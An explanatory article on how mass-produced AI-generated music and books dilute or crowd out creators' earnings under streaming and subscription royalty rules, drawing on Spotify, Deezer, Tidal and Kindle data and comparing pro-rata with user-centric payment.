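# How mass-produced AI content affects revenue-sharing systems that pay creators

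## How platforms share revenue with creators

Online platforms for music, books, video, images and software keep part of the revenue from subscribers, advertisers and buyers and pay the rest to creators under a set rule. Most of these rules date from a time when a song or a novel took days or months of work. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code from a short instruction, has brought the cost of producing another work close to zero, and people now upload such works in very large numbers.

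How mass-produced AI content affects other creators depends first on the payment rule. If a platform divides a single sum among all works, a new upload can lower a song's earnings even if the song keeps all its listeners. Economists and platforms call it dilution when existing works earn less because the number of works sharing the revenue has grown faster than the revenue. If the platform pays for each sale, existing creators lose money only when buyers choose a new work instead of theirs.

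Arguments about AI content and creator pay often conflate the share of uploads made by AI, the share of listening or reading those uploads get, the money they earn, and the change in what other creators earn. These measures can differ widely. AI-made songs can account for most of a platform's uploads and receive almost none of its payouts, because a song that nobody plays earns nothing.

### Dividing a subscription pool

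Music streaming services and Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's reading subscription, both pay from a royalty pool: the part of a platform's revenue for a period that the platform sets aside to divide among creators or rights holders (whoever owns or controls the work). The usual method of division is pro-rata payment, in which each work receives a part of the whole pool equal to its share of all plays, views or pages read on the platform. If R is the pool, s the number of plays of one work and S the number of plays of all works together, then

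income of the work = R × s / S

A hypothetical music service has 1 million subscribers who each pay $10 a month. It collects $10 million a month and puts 70% of that, $7 million, into the pool for rights holders. If subscribers play 1 billion tracks that month, each play is worth $7 million divided by 1 billion, or $0.007, and a song with 100,000 plays earns its rights holders $700.

The service doesn't set the $0.007 per play in advance. It calculates the rate by dividing R by S after the month ends. Suppose the same subscribers play 2 billion tracks the next month. The pool is still $7 million, so each play is now worth $0.0035. A song that again gets 100,000 plays earns $350, half as much as the month before, although the service has paid out the same total.

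Spotify, the largest music streaming service, makes the same point when artists complain about its low "rate per stream". The rate is total payouts divided by total streams, so it tends to be high on a service whose customers listen little. Spotify has a commercial reason to play the number down, because its customers listen a lot, but the arithmetic is right. Spotify also argues that heavy listening keeps people subscribing and so enlarges the pool, but that is a separate claim about R and needs its own evidence.

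The imaginary service's proportions are close to Spotify's. Charlie Hellman, Spotify's head of music, wrote in *From $11B in 2025 Payouts to What We're Building for Artists* (2026) that the company paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, almost 70% of its revenue. Spotify's calculation has more steps, though. It first subtracts taxes, card fees and sales commissions from revenue. It then calculates royalties separately for each country, so an artist with 1% of the streams in one country earns 1% of the recording royalties there, and a play in one country can be worth several times a play in another. Since April 2024, it has also excluded tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous twelve months from the recording royalty pool.

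R is not always a simple percentage of revenue, either. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Music and streaming final report* (2022), based on an inquiry with access to confidential contracts, found that record companies' licences typically combine a revenue share with a minimum fee per subscriber, and sometimes with a guaranteed lump sum. These minimums protect record companies if a service cuts its prices. They don't change how much one song earns relative to another, because the money is divided by share of plays afterwards.

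Under pro-rata payment, very active listeners in effect spend the fees of less active ones, as Jensen (2024) explains in *Rethinking Music Streaming Royalties*. Critics raised this side effect well before generative AI. In the example, each subscriber contributes $7 to the pool. Somebody who plays 3,000 tracks in the month directs $21 of it, and somebody who plays 100 tracks directs 70 cents. Paying by play count also attracts fraud, because bots can produce plays as well as people can. The industry uses the term "artificial streams" for plays that bots or paid accounts produce to collect royalties or raise a work's rank.

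The main alternative is user-centric payment. *Revenue Sharing at Music Streaming Platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2025) defines this as dividing each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber played, in proportion to the plays. If a subscriber listened to only one artist all month, the full $7 would go to that artist's rights holders, regardless of what other subscribers played.

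Kindle Unlimited uses the pro-rata formula but counts pages instead of plays. Amazon renamed the service Kindle+ in October 2026 but kept the same rules and $11.99 monthly price, according to *Kindle Unlimited is dropping the Unlimited to go Plus* (McNeal, 2026). Authors who enrol a book receive a share of a monthly fund equal to their share of all the pages that subscribers read or listen to. A page counts only the first time a given subscriber reaches it, according to Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+*. Unlike in music, the company decides the size of the fund, R. Amazon reviews the amount every month, with the stated aim of making enrolment attractive to authors, and announces it afterwards. If subscribers read more pages, the payment per page falls unless Amazon adds money. Amazon put total author earnings under the enrolment programme at $67.0 million for June 2026, which is enough to attract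 volume publishing.

### Advertising, sales and jobs

YouTube, by contrast, pays creators 55% of the net revenue from advertisements on their own long videos. Other uploaders' views don't enter that calculation, so new AI-generated videos reduce a creator's income only if they draw viewers away or add enough advertising space to lower what advertisers pay for each slot. For Shorts, its brief vertical videos, YouTube allocates money from a common pool by share of views and pays creators 45% of their allocation. It also divides part of its subscription revenue by watch time and views. A flood of AI-generated uploads therefore threatens income from long videos and income from Shorts in different ways.

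A third arrangement is a royalty on each sale or licence. A stock-image agency pays the photographer part of the fee when a customer licenses a picture, and an app store pays the developer the price of the app minus a commission. Amazon also pays royalties on e-books sold outside the subscription. In Brazil, Japan, India and Mexico, the rate is 70% if the author has enrolled the book in Amazon's programme and meets its pricing conditions, and 35% if the book is not enrolled. A thousand new books on the same subject don't change these rates, but they may change how many copies an older book sells and at what price.

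Freelance platforms do not share revenue with workers. A client and a worker agree on a price for one job, such as a translation or a logo, and the platform that introduced them charges a fee. Freelancers still face competition from cheap AI content. Other freelancers can use generative tools to bid for more jobs at lower prices, and clients can use a model to do the work themselves instead of hiring through the platform.

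In all these markets, the danger to existing creators is crowding out, where AI-generated works reduce the output or sales of human-made ones. This can also happen on a music service when listeners switch from one track to another. Researchers can calculate the dilution of a pool from the payment rule, the plays and the revenue. They can't calculate crowding out this way because it depends on whether buyers treat the new works as substitutes for the old, which has to be measured from what buyers did.

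### From the payout to the artist's income

Money from a platform can pass through several intermediaries before it reaches a creator. The route is especially long in music because every track involves two sets of rights, one covering the recording and the other covering the song itself, meaning the melody and words. Spotify sends around four-fifths of the money it pays out to the recording side and one-fifth to the songwriting side. The recording money goes to a record label or to a distributor, a company that delivers tracks to the streaming services for the artist. The songwriting money passes through publishers and through collecting societies, which license songs and collect royalties for many writers. Each of these intermediaries may keep a share before passing the rest to the artist or songwriter.

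An artist's share of streaming revenue depends on their contract. The Competition and Markets Authority lists five ways to release music: through a major label (Sony, Universal or Warner), an independent label, a company that sells individual label services, a do-it-yourself distribution platform, or a manager who hires a team and arranges distribution. In 2021, the major labels paid their UK artists an average royalty of 26.3% of the labels' UK streaming revenue from those artists. Artists who release their own music through a distributor can keep nearly all the revenue after fees.

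Of the $700 the song earned, $560 goes to the recording side and $140 to the songwriting side. At the average rate for the major labels' UK artists, the label credits the performer with about $147 of the $560, and a producer's royalty usually comes out of that. A performer who released the same recording without a label would keep most of the $560. Either performer would also receive the songwriting money if they wrote the song, minus whatever a publisher and the collecting societies take.

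An artist signed to a label may not receive even the $147. Labels commonly pay an advance when they sign an artist and fund the recording, then keep the artist's royalties until they have recovered both amounts. In the regulator's illustrative example, with an advance of £50,000, recording costs of £15,667 and a 25% royalty, an artist with 1 million streams a month starts to receive royalties only in the sixth year. An artist with half as many streams receives none in ten years. In both cases the artist keeps the advance. If platform payouts fall, self-releasing musicians will therefore see the change as soon as their distributor passes on the smaller payment. A musician whose royalties are still repaying an advance may notice nothing for years except a longer wait, and the label bears the loss in the meantime.

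SCL's summary of the same inquiry, *CMA will take no further action in music streaming market investigation*, reports that an artist could expect around £12,000 from 12 million UK streams in 2021, or a tenth of a penny per stream, and that fewer than 1% of artists reach that many streams. The platforms cannot supply such figures. Spotify, for example, says it has no knowledge of the contracts between artists and their labels. Its published totals therefore show what it paid to rights holders, and a change in them is only indirect evidence of a change in what musicians earn.

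### What counts as AI-generated

A work is fully AI-generated if a generative model produced all of its content. In music, for example, a person might type a description into a generator such as Suno or Udio and upload the resulting file. Much other work combines AI and human effort, and the organisations that count or label it use different cutoffs for calling it AI-generated.

For books, Amazon's *Content Guidelines* distinguish between text, images and translations created by an AI tool and those created by a person. If a tool created the content, it is AI-generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards", and the publisher must tell Amazon. If the author wrote the text and used a tool to correct it or suggest ideas, the content is AI-assisted and the author need not report it. The rule also applies to covers and illustrations, so an author who writes a novel alone but uses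 an image generator for the cover must declare the cover. A count of these declarations can therefore include books written by people.

ARIA, the Australian recording-industry body that compiles the national charts, classifies tracks by how their main creative elements were made. A track is AI-generated if a model produced the lead vocal or a key instrumental part, and AI-assisted if people performed the lead vocal and primary instruments but used AI for some other expressive element. If a band plays every instrument behind a synthetic lead singer, the track counts as AI-generated, even though it is not fully AI-generated.

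The French streaming service Deezer doesn't rely on uploaders to disclose AI-generated music, but uses software that searches each recording for the usually inaudible traces that generative models leave in the sound. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the software misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in every 10,000 human-made ones. These are the company's own figures for a product that it also sells to others. If they are even roughly right, Deezer's counts come close to measuring fully AI-generated music. They presumably leave out much AI-assisted music, such as songs that a chatbot wrote and human musicians recorded, because the software only detects traces in the audio.

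Spotify has called the use of AI in music "a spectrum, not a binary" and relies on disclosure. In 2026 it began testing credits that show whether AI contributed to a track's vocals, lyrics or production, and Apple Music introduced similar tags. Both depend on what artists, labels and distributors choose to report, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits*, so a track without a credit may still contain AI. The credits do not affect payment. Spotify treats all music equally whatever tools made it, and in the formula R × s / S, a genuine play of a fully AI-generated track that qualifies for royalties counts as much as a play of any other.

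## How much AI-generated music is uploaded and how much is heard

On a service that pays by share of plays, it is worth adding a track if its expected income exceeds the cost of making and distributing it. Let n be the number of paid plays an uploader expects the track to get, r the payment per play and c the cost of the track. The condition is

n × r > c

Music generators have cut the cost of making and releasing a track to about two cents. In *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026) found that a Suno or Udio subscription costing about $100 a year allowed roughly 500 songs a month, each ready in about a minute. Spotify and Apple Music accept music only through approved distributors, and eight of the eleven distributors in the study charged a flat fee of $18 to $25 a year. An uploader could therefore release 6,000 tracks a year for about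 $125.

A play on Spotify earns roughly $0.003, based on the researchers' estimate that 6,000 plays a month bring in about $200 a year. At that rate, the 6,000 tracks cover their cost with about 42,000 plays, or seven each. A single song with 42,000 plays, a modest success for a new act, would earn the same amount. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, who ran experiments on how listeners respond to AI music, note that a million songs with one stream each are worth as much as one song with a million streams. A band that spends $3,000 recording one song needs about a million streams to recover that cost.

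Spotify pays recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in twelve months, so tracks with seven plays each earn none. To recover the cost of about two cents per track, the uploader therefore depends on a small share of tracks, needing about 42 of the 6,000 (0.7%) to reach 1,000 plays.

The flat distribution fee matters as much as the low price of generating music. CD Baby, another distributor in the study, charged $9.99 per track and kept 9% of the royalties. Releasing 6,000 tracks through CD Baby would cost almost $60,000, and each track would need about 3,700 plays to earn back its fee.

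Distributors did little to filter out AI music. In late 2025, Wu and colleagues submitted 88 fully AI-generated tracks, eight to each of eleven distributors. Nine approved all eight, including four of the five whose policies prohibited such music at the time. The other two rejected 15 tracks between them, and neither gave AI as the reason.

### Uploads and plays on Deezer, Apple Music and Tidal

Deezer's count of fully AI-generated uploads, which began in January 2025, is the longest-running available. MyJoyOnline's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* and The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) give the early counts. Dynamoi's *Deezer's AI Crackdown* (2025) gives the figures for November 2025, and Ingham's *The AI Music Streaming Flood* (2026) gives those for April 2026.

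| Month | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of uploads | Share of plays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% | | MyJoyOnline; The Next Web |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | | MyJoyOnline; The Next Web |
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% | about 0.5% | MyJoyOnline |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | | Dynamoi |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% | | Ingham |
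| June 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% | Deezer |

Deezer announced in July 2026 that AI-generated tracks had passed half of all uploads, but according to the announcement's notes, the 50% figure applies to peak days in June. By October, Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks in total, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

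Nearly all the growth in uploads has come from AI, while uploads of human-made music have held steady. Ingham points out that if 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day were 44% of the total in April 2026, Deezer was receiving about 170,000 tracks a day. That leaves about 95,000 human-made tracks, compared with about 90,000 in January 2025. The June figures imply a similar number.

The share of plays also rose, from about 0.5% to between 1% and 3%, but it is still far smaller than the share of uploads. Deezer classed up to 85% of the plays of AI tracks in 2025 as fraudulent. It attributes the small share of plays to its policy of keeping these tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists. That can't be the whole explanation, because AI music also gets few plays on Spotify, which had no such blanket exclusion when Wu and colleagues studied it. Apple Music has also reported that fully AI-generated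 music made up more than a third of its monthly uploads but less than 0.5% of listening (Alston, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*, August 2026).

Tidal, a smaller service, published figures in November 2026 when it announced a ban on fully AI-generated music. According to *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026), such tracks made up 43% of deliveries over the previous 90 days and more than 60% on 6 November. About 27 million tracks in the catalogue carried Tidal's AI tag, and 94% of those came from Suno. Over three months, 96% of the tagged tracks had no plays, so only about 1.1 million were played at least once.

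Most human-made music is obscure too. Ingham reports, using data from the analytics company Luminate, that streaming services held 253 million tracks at the end of 2025. About 88% of them had fewer than 1,000 plays that year, and 55.3 million, or 22%, had none. Comparing this 22% with Tidal's 96% exaggerates how much worse AI tracks do, because the 22% covers a full year on many services, while Tidal's figure covers three months on one small service, where a track can easily go unplayed while it finds listeners elsewhere. A fair comparison would measure AI and human-made music on the same service over the same months.

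### AI tracks in Spotify's catalogue

Wu and colleagues made that comparison for Spotify. They started from a list of 256 million Spotify tracks that the activist group Anna's Archive had collected and released, with titles, artists, dates and play counts but no audio. Removing duplicates left about 185 million tracks, including 53 million from January 2024 or later. Spotify doesn't label AI music comprehensively, so the researchers looked up the newer tracks on Deezer and used Deezer's AI labels for the 40.7 million they found there. Most of the rest came from countries where Deezer does not operate, such as India and Russia.

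Fully AI-generated tracks rose from under 1% of weekly releases in January 2024 to just over 40% in early November 2025. In that November week, the researchers counted 202,046 AI tracks, 238,646 human-made ones and 60,022 that they could not classify. By then, AI tracks made up 5.1% of the catalogue. The true number of uploads was higher, because the count could not include the 75 million tracks Spotify had already deleted as spam.

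Spotify shows a play count only once a track has reached 1,000 plays. By the end of May 2026, 92.7% of the AI tracks were still below that level, compared with 67.5% of the human-made ones. The AI tracks were newer on average, which probably explains part of this gap. But the gap was proportionally larger at higher play counts. Between January and May 2026, 1% of human-made tracks gained at least 100,000 plays, compared with 0.1% of AI tracks, and 0.02% of human-made tracks gained at least 10 million, compared with 0.0002% of AI tracks.

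AI acts also struggled to build an audience. The researchers defined an artist's first hit as their first song to reach the top 1% of its category, and compared the daily plays of songs released before and after it. The median rose 16-fold for human musicians but only five-fold for AI musicians, which suggests that people who liked one AI song were less likely to look for another by the same act.

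Wu and colleagues used the play counts to estimate that AI tracks received about 0.3% of Spotify's payouts in each of the first five months of 2026, or $13.4 million in total. Only about 7% of AI tracks earned anything. Of those, 76.5% earned less than $10, and 1,632 tracks earned more than $1,000. The estimate assumes every play pays the same amount wherever the listener lives, so it could be too high or too low.

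The $13.4 million earned over five months averages about $1.40 for each of the roughly 9.4 million AI tracks in the catalogue, far more than the two cents that a track costs. The typical AI track earned nothing, but the average return partly explains why people keep uploading.

However, the average is a poor guide for anyone planning to upload in bulk. The researchers used "slop", a derogatory term for low-effort AI content, to describe the output of the 2.7% of AI artists who released at least 30 tracks a month. They based the label on release rate because they had no way to measure quality. By October 2025, this group was producing more than half of all new AI tracks. In the latest month with data, it had 1,772 tracks with at least 6,000 plays a month, compared with 6,703 for all other AI artists. Most of the bulk uploaders earned nothing in January 2026, and those who released more tracks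 did not reliably earn more.

A few of the artists did earn hundreds of dollars per track. Wu and colleagues found no trait that they shared and suspected that some used bots to inflate their play counts. If so, people's real listening was worth less than the $13.4 million.

The researchers also studied how listeners might come across AI music. Spotify suggests songs to play after each track, and they collected 3.5 billion of these links among 33 million tracks. Only 1.2% of the tracks were AI-generated, though AI music may have been underrepresented because the search began with songs from Spotify's official playlists. Of the human-made tracks, 84% had no links to AI tracks, while nearly 40% of the average AI track's links led to other AI tracks. Similarity of genre did not explain this clustering.

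The researchers simulated 500,000 one-hour sessions of passive listening, each starting with a popular human-made song and following links at random for 20 more tracks. At least one AI-generated track came up in 4.4% of sessions. After an AI track, the chance that the next one was also AI-generated was 39%. The simulation left out each listener's history, which real recommendations depend on, but it shows how someone could listen for weeks without hearing an AI track and then hear several in a row.

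### Whether listeners like it

Wu and colleagues infer from the scarcity of AI tracks in the recommendation network that listeners strongly prefer human-made music. Experiments in which people rate songs without knowing who made them suggest otherwise. Friedrichsen and colleagues ran one in 2024 with pop and electronic dance songs. They varied whether a song was human-made or AI-generated and whether they told listeners which it was, then measured how much listeners wanted to hear the song again and how much they would pay to hear it.

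On average, participants said they were more likely to listen again to the AI-generated songs than to the human-made ones. Telling them that a song was AI-generated reduced their wish to hear it again and the amount they would pay, mainly among pop listeners. The researchers' summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear whether disclosure reduced interest by more than the AI-generated songs' initial advantage. In a separate experiment the same year, which used only electronic dance music, disclosure did not lower people's ratings of songs or playlists.

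Other evidence also suggests that most people can't tell AI-generated music from human-made music. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, commissioned by Deezer, 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human-made song. Guessing should have produced more than 3% correct answers, so respondents probably tended to mistake the AI songs for human-made ones. A test with three songs doesn't measure how well people would do across a whole playlist.

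AI labels can hardly explain why AI tracks get so few plays on Spotify, because most listeners there saw no label. A more likely reason is that the tracks are obscure. A new track by an unknown act has no fans waiting for it and usually nobody promoting it, and most human-made tracks in that position also get few plays. If obscurity is the reason, the low share of listening reflects how seldom people come across AI music more than how much they dislike it, and a service that recommended more of it could raise the share.

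Many people have AI-generated music in their playlists without knowing it. In the 2026 edition of the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer compared this with its data on more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% of whom already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists.

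The two percentages describe different groups of people, and the 57% figure is compatible with AI-generated music making up well below 1% of listening. If 3 in every 1,000 saved tracks were AI-generated and they were spread at random, a person with 280 saved tracks would have a 57% chance of having at least one. The finding does show that AI music reaches many people, if only in small amounts. But curiosity about it seems to be fading. In 2026, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once to find out what it was like, down five percentage points from 2025.

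### How reliable the counts are

The counts from Deezer, Tidal and Wu and colleagues depend on detection software. The method behind Deezer's detector analyzes a track's spectrogram, which shows how much energy the recording has at each frequency over time. Songs from Suno and Udio have artificial peaks in their spectrograms, and a simple classifier can learn the pattern from examples. Each generator leaves a different pattern, so the software can also identify which one made the track.

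Wu and colleagues tested an open-source version of this detector on 1,000 songs from Suno and Udio and 1,000 human-made songs released before 2021. It caught 99.6% of the AI songs and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the human-made ones. The best of three rival methods caught 68% at the same false-alarm rate. These results broadly support the miss rate Deezer states for its own detector, but the sample is much too small to confirm its stated false-alarm rate, which is very low.

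False alarms make almost no difference to the totals. At Deezer's stated rate, the software would mislabel as AI fewer than nine of the roughly 90,000 human-made tracks that arrive each day. Tidal uses a different detector, from the French company Ircam Amplify, whose chief executive puts false alarms below 0.02%. Boles (2026), in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*, notes that this is the vendor's claim and not an audited result. Tidal expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 AI tracks a day. If those are 43% of deliveries, about 110,000 other tracks arrive daily, and an error rate of 0.02% would mislabel about 20 of them, though each error could keep a musician's release off the service. The totals are also supported by the similar results from the two services' separately developed detectors, which both showed an AI share of uploads between 40% and 50% in 2026.

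Deliberate evasion could cause much larger errors. Wu and colleagues made 20 songs with Suno and altered each in one of four ways: MP3 compression, a pitch change, added reverb, or reconstruction by another AI model. Only the pitch change was noticeable to a listener. They then uploaded the songs to Deezer, which failed to label any of them. When they retrained their own copy of the detector on altered songs, it detected these alterations with 95% accuracy, but a new kind of alteration might still get through. Deezer told the researchers it had seen little sign of people trying to fool its detector. But successful attempts are hard to see, so the published counts are best read as minimums.

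Deezer also failed to label the songs that the researchers had made with two free, open-source generators, DiffRhythm and ACE-Step. To estimate how much AI music Deezer might be missing as a result, they built a separate detector for those two programs and ran it on 10,000 recent tracks that Deezer had classed as human-made. It flagged 0.4% of them, too few to change the overall findings.

Partly AI-generated music leaves a much larger gap in the counts. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters in November 2026 that tracks made with some AI assistance remain harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026). Tidal tags only wholly AI-generated recordings but plans to extend the label to "substantially" AI-generated ones, according to Mixdown's *Tidal will stop paying royalties on 100% AI-generated music from July 15* (2026). A song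 with a human singer over a generated backing track may therefore count as human-made. Human-made tracks could also be counted as AI-generated, because Deezer labels whole albums, and Wu and colleagues count every track on an album as AI-generated if any one of them is. They checked several well-known AI acts and found that none mixed the two kinds of track.

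## What extra works do to a shared royalty pool

A new track lowers what other tracks earn from a shared pool only when people play it. The size of the loss follows from the pro-rata formula, R × s / S. Let a be the AI-generated tracks' share of paid plays, meaning plays that count towards royalties. Then

income of AI tracks = R × a

income of all other tracks = R × (1 − a)

Without AI tracks, the other tracks would have divided all of R. If R stays the same, together they lose the fraction a of R that goes to AI tracks.

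These equations don't include the number of AI tracks, so a million new tracks that nobody played would not reduce what other creators earn. A group's share of the catalogue is also a poor guide to its share of the pool. Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* reports that 541,000 tracks, about 0.2% of all available music, accounted for 49.4% of the world's audio streaming in 2025.

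A growing pool can make up for the loss. The other creators together earn as much as before if the pool grows by

required growth = a / (1 − a)

When a is 3%, the pool has to grow by 3.1% for other creators to earn as much as they did last year, because AI tracks also receive 3% of the added money. The hypothetical service with 1 million subscribers would need about 31,000 more subscribers. But this growth only cancels the effect of AI tracks if the tracks caused it. If those subscribers would have joined anyway, other creators earn the same as last year but 3% less than they would have earned without AI tracks.

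### The loss at current levels of listening

Take Deezer's highest figures, with AI tracks getting 3% of plays and 85% of those plays fraudulent, as in 2025. Deezer pays no royalties on manipulated plays it detects. Of every 100 plays, 3 are of AI tracks. The service throws out 2.55 of them, which leaves 0.45 AI plays among 97.45 paid plays:

a = 0.45 / 97.45 = 0.46%

The result depends on how many fraudulent plays the service catches. Earlier in 2025, Deezer put the fraudulent share at about 70%, according to Michigan Public (2025), and at that rate *a* would be 0.92%. If AI tracks get only 1% of plays and the service removes 85% of those plays, *a* is 0.15%. The calculation assumes that no plays of human-made tracks are fraudulent.

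On the hypothetical service, 0.46% of the $7 million monthly pool is about $32,000. The song that earned $700 would now earn $697. The table gives these amounts for larger values of a, assuming the pool is fixed and the song keeps its share of the plays that go to human-made music.

| AI share of paid plays | Monthly income of AI tracks | Income of the $700 song | Pool growth needed to offset the loss |
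|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46% | $32,000 | $697 | 0.46% |
| 3% | $210,000 | $679 | 3.1% |
| 10% | $700,000 | $630 | 11.1% |
| 25% | $1,750,000 | $525 | 33.3% |

AI tracks would need about 22 times the paid plays they have in the first row for other creators to lose 10% of their royalties. If the service kept removing 85% of AI plays as fraudulent, AI tracks would have to make up 43% of all plays to cause a 10% loss, and 69% to cause a 25% loss. Wendel cites an industry forecast that puts nearly 25% of creators' revenue at risk by 2028. Dilution alone could not cause a loss that large without an enormous change in what people listen to.

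In February 2026, several artists' rights groups claimed in an open letter, "Say No To Suno", that AI content "dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists" (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*). The claim is correct, but the amounts are small so far. At Wu and colleagues' estimate for Spotify, 0.3% of payouts, the $700 song would lose $2.10. Spotify's 1,000-play threshold has a similar-sized effect in the other direction. Jensen calculates from Spotify's figures that it shifts 0.5% of the money to the tracks that qualify.

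### Pro-rata and user-centric payment compared

The payment rule makes a large difference when people who play AI music also listen a lot. Suppose a service has two subscribers who each add $7 to the pool. In one month, the first plays 100 human-made tracks and the second plays 900 AI-generated ones. Under pro-rata payment, the AI tracks have 90% of the plays, so they get $12.60 of the $14 and the human musicians get $1.40. Under user-centric payment, each side gets $7.

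The result reverses if the subscriber who plays AI tracks is the light listener. With 100 AI plays against 900 human-made ones, AI tracks receive $1.40 under pro-rata payment and $7 under user-centric payment. If AI tracks make up 3% of every subscriber's plays, they receive 3% of the pool under both rules. In general, the AI share of the pool under user-centric payment is the simple average of each subscriber's AI share, while pro-rata payment weights that average by how much each person listens. User-centric payment therefore protects human musicians from AI tracks only if those tracks make up a larger share of heavy listeners' plays than of light listeners' plays.

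Economists disagree about which rule is better overall. *Revenue-Sharing Allocation Strategies for Two-Sided Media Platforms* (Alaei, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analysed which artists a service can keep under each rule and proved that the service and its artists can both prefer pro-rata payment, even though heavy listeners direct other people's fees. An artist whose fans listen a lot earns more under that rule, and if the artist is popular enough, the service may have to pay that much to make a profit. This argument has little force for AI tracks, because a track that cost two cents to make doesn't need a subsidy to stay on the service, and if it were withdrawn, somebody could generate another.

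Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero began instead with principles that a fair rule might satisfy. In their model, a rule gives every artist a popularity score and divides the money in proportion to the scores. They make two basic demands:

- If every subscriber plays one artist twice as often as another, the first artist's score is twice as high.
- Scores calculated separately for two groups of subscribers add up to the score for both groups together.

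Many rules meet these demands, so the proof doesn't settle whether plays or subscribers should count equally. Pro-rata payment is the only one of these rules that treats subscribers alike whenever they play an artist equally often, whatever else they play, while user-centric payment is the only one that gives every subscriber the same total influence.

The same economists also favour user-centric payment because it limits how much one account can add to an artist's income, which helps against fraud, and because it guarantees that any group of artists receives at least the fees of subscribers who listen only to them. Pro-rata payment fails to do this in the two-listener example, where the human musicians would earn more by moving to their own service with their one listener and that person's $7. The model probably understates what popular artists could gain by leaving, because it assumes that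 only subscribers who play no other artists would follow them.

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero's later paper, *Monotonicity in streaming problems* (2026), favours pro-rata payment on a different test, whether an artist who gets more plays always earns at least as much. Under user-centric payment, an artist can earn less despite getting more plays. In one of the paper's examples, an artist has 10 plays from a subscriber who plays one other artist equally often, and so receives half of that subscriber's $7 fee, or $3.50. The artist then loses this listener and gains 30 plays from someone who plays another artist 70 times. The artist's plays have tripled, but their income has fallen to 30% of one fee, or $2.10. Under pro-rata payment, it would have risen from $1.56 to $3.82.

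Pro-rata payment passed all five of the paper's tests of this kind, but the tests apply to popularity scores, not payments. Under pro-rata payment, an artist's score is the number of plays they receive. Extra plays for other artists can reduce the artist's payment without lowering that score, which is what happens when AI tracks dilute a pool.

### Who gains and loses in real listening data

*Music streaming* (2021), by France's national music centre (CNM), used 2019 data from Deezer to calculate what would happen if the service switched to user-centric payment. Heavy listeners were 31% of users but determined where 69% of the royalties went. Under user-centric payment, they would have determined where 31% went. The ten most-played artists would have lost 17.2% of their royalties on average, while artists ranked below 10,000 would have gained 5.2%, an average of less than €10 a year each.

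Differences between genres were larger. Royalties for rap would have fallen by 21% and for hip-hop by 19%, while classical music would have gained 24% and rock 13%. CNM attributes these changes to how much music each genre's listeners play. A survey-based study of German listeners by Meyn and colleagues also found that money would move from mainstream to niche genres. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero report that the shift would be nearly €170 million a year at Spotify. Michel Clement, who led the study, pointed out that genres with short songs profit most from pro-rata payment because the service counts tracks, not minutes (Universität Hamburg, 2022). Uploaders who use music generators can take advantage of this by making every track short.

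The evidence on little-known artists is less consistent. In *Alternative payment models in the music streaming market*, Moreau, Wikström and colleagues (2024) simulated a switch to user-centric payment using 890 million plays by 154,505 users in France over a year. They found that rap and hip-hop, new releases, superstars and the least popular artists would lose most. CNM found that artists below rank 10,000 would gain as a group, but that group is so broad that it could contain both winners and losers. Most AI tracks are new and very little played, so the 2024 study suggests that user-centric payment would reduce their income. But AI tracks may attract different listeners from other obscure new releases, and neither study measured them separately.

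Other changes to the rules tend to move less money or have side effects. Moreau and colleagues also tested an "artist-centric" system, which is meant to favour professional musicians, and found that it did not significantly improve their pay. *Expectation Meets Reality* (Jensen and Wikström, 2025) compares five alternatives using data from 160,000 users of a French service. Some of these systems moved revenue to artists with loyal fans, and others worked against their stated aims. Rewarding loyalty would probably reduce payments to AI acts, since people who like one AI song seldom seem to look for more by the same act.

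Switching to user-centric payment, which pays artists according to what each subscriber plays, looks like a disproportionate remedy for dilution. At current levels of listening, AI tracks cost a rap musician under pro-rata payment around 0.5% of their royalties. The switch would cost the same musician about a fifth, based on CNM's average for the genre. There may be good reasons to switch, but a service that did so only because of AI would mostly be moving money from some human musicians to others.

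### Why the pool attracts too many tracks

Economists call it excess entry when more sellers join a market than would be best for buyers and sellers combined. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston gave the standard explanation in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986). A new seller counts all its income as a gain, including income from customers who would otherwise have bought from rivals. Because it ignores what those rivals lose, it may enter even if its entry costs more than it adds to the market as a whole.

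A fixed royalty pool is an extreme case, because everything a new track earns comes out of other tracks' income. If the uploader who spends $125 a year to make and release 6,000 tracks earns $126 from them, the uploader makes a $1 profit and has a reason to do it again, but other creators lose $126. Creators as a group, including the uploader, lose the $125 that went to the music generator and the distributor.

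This also helps explain why uploads can so far outpace listening. At two cents a track, royalties of $32,000 would pay for 1.6 million tracks. Uploaders can keep adding tracks until their total costs equal their total income, even if hardly anyone plays most of them. Cheaper generation increases the number of tracks a given share of the pool can pay for, but it doesn't by itself raise the AI share.

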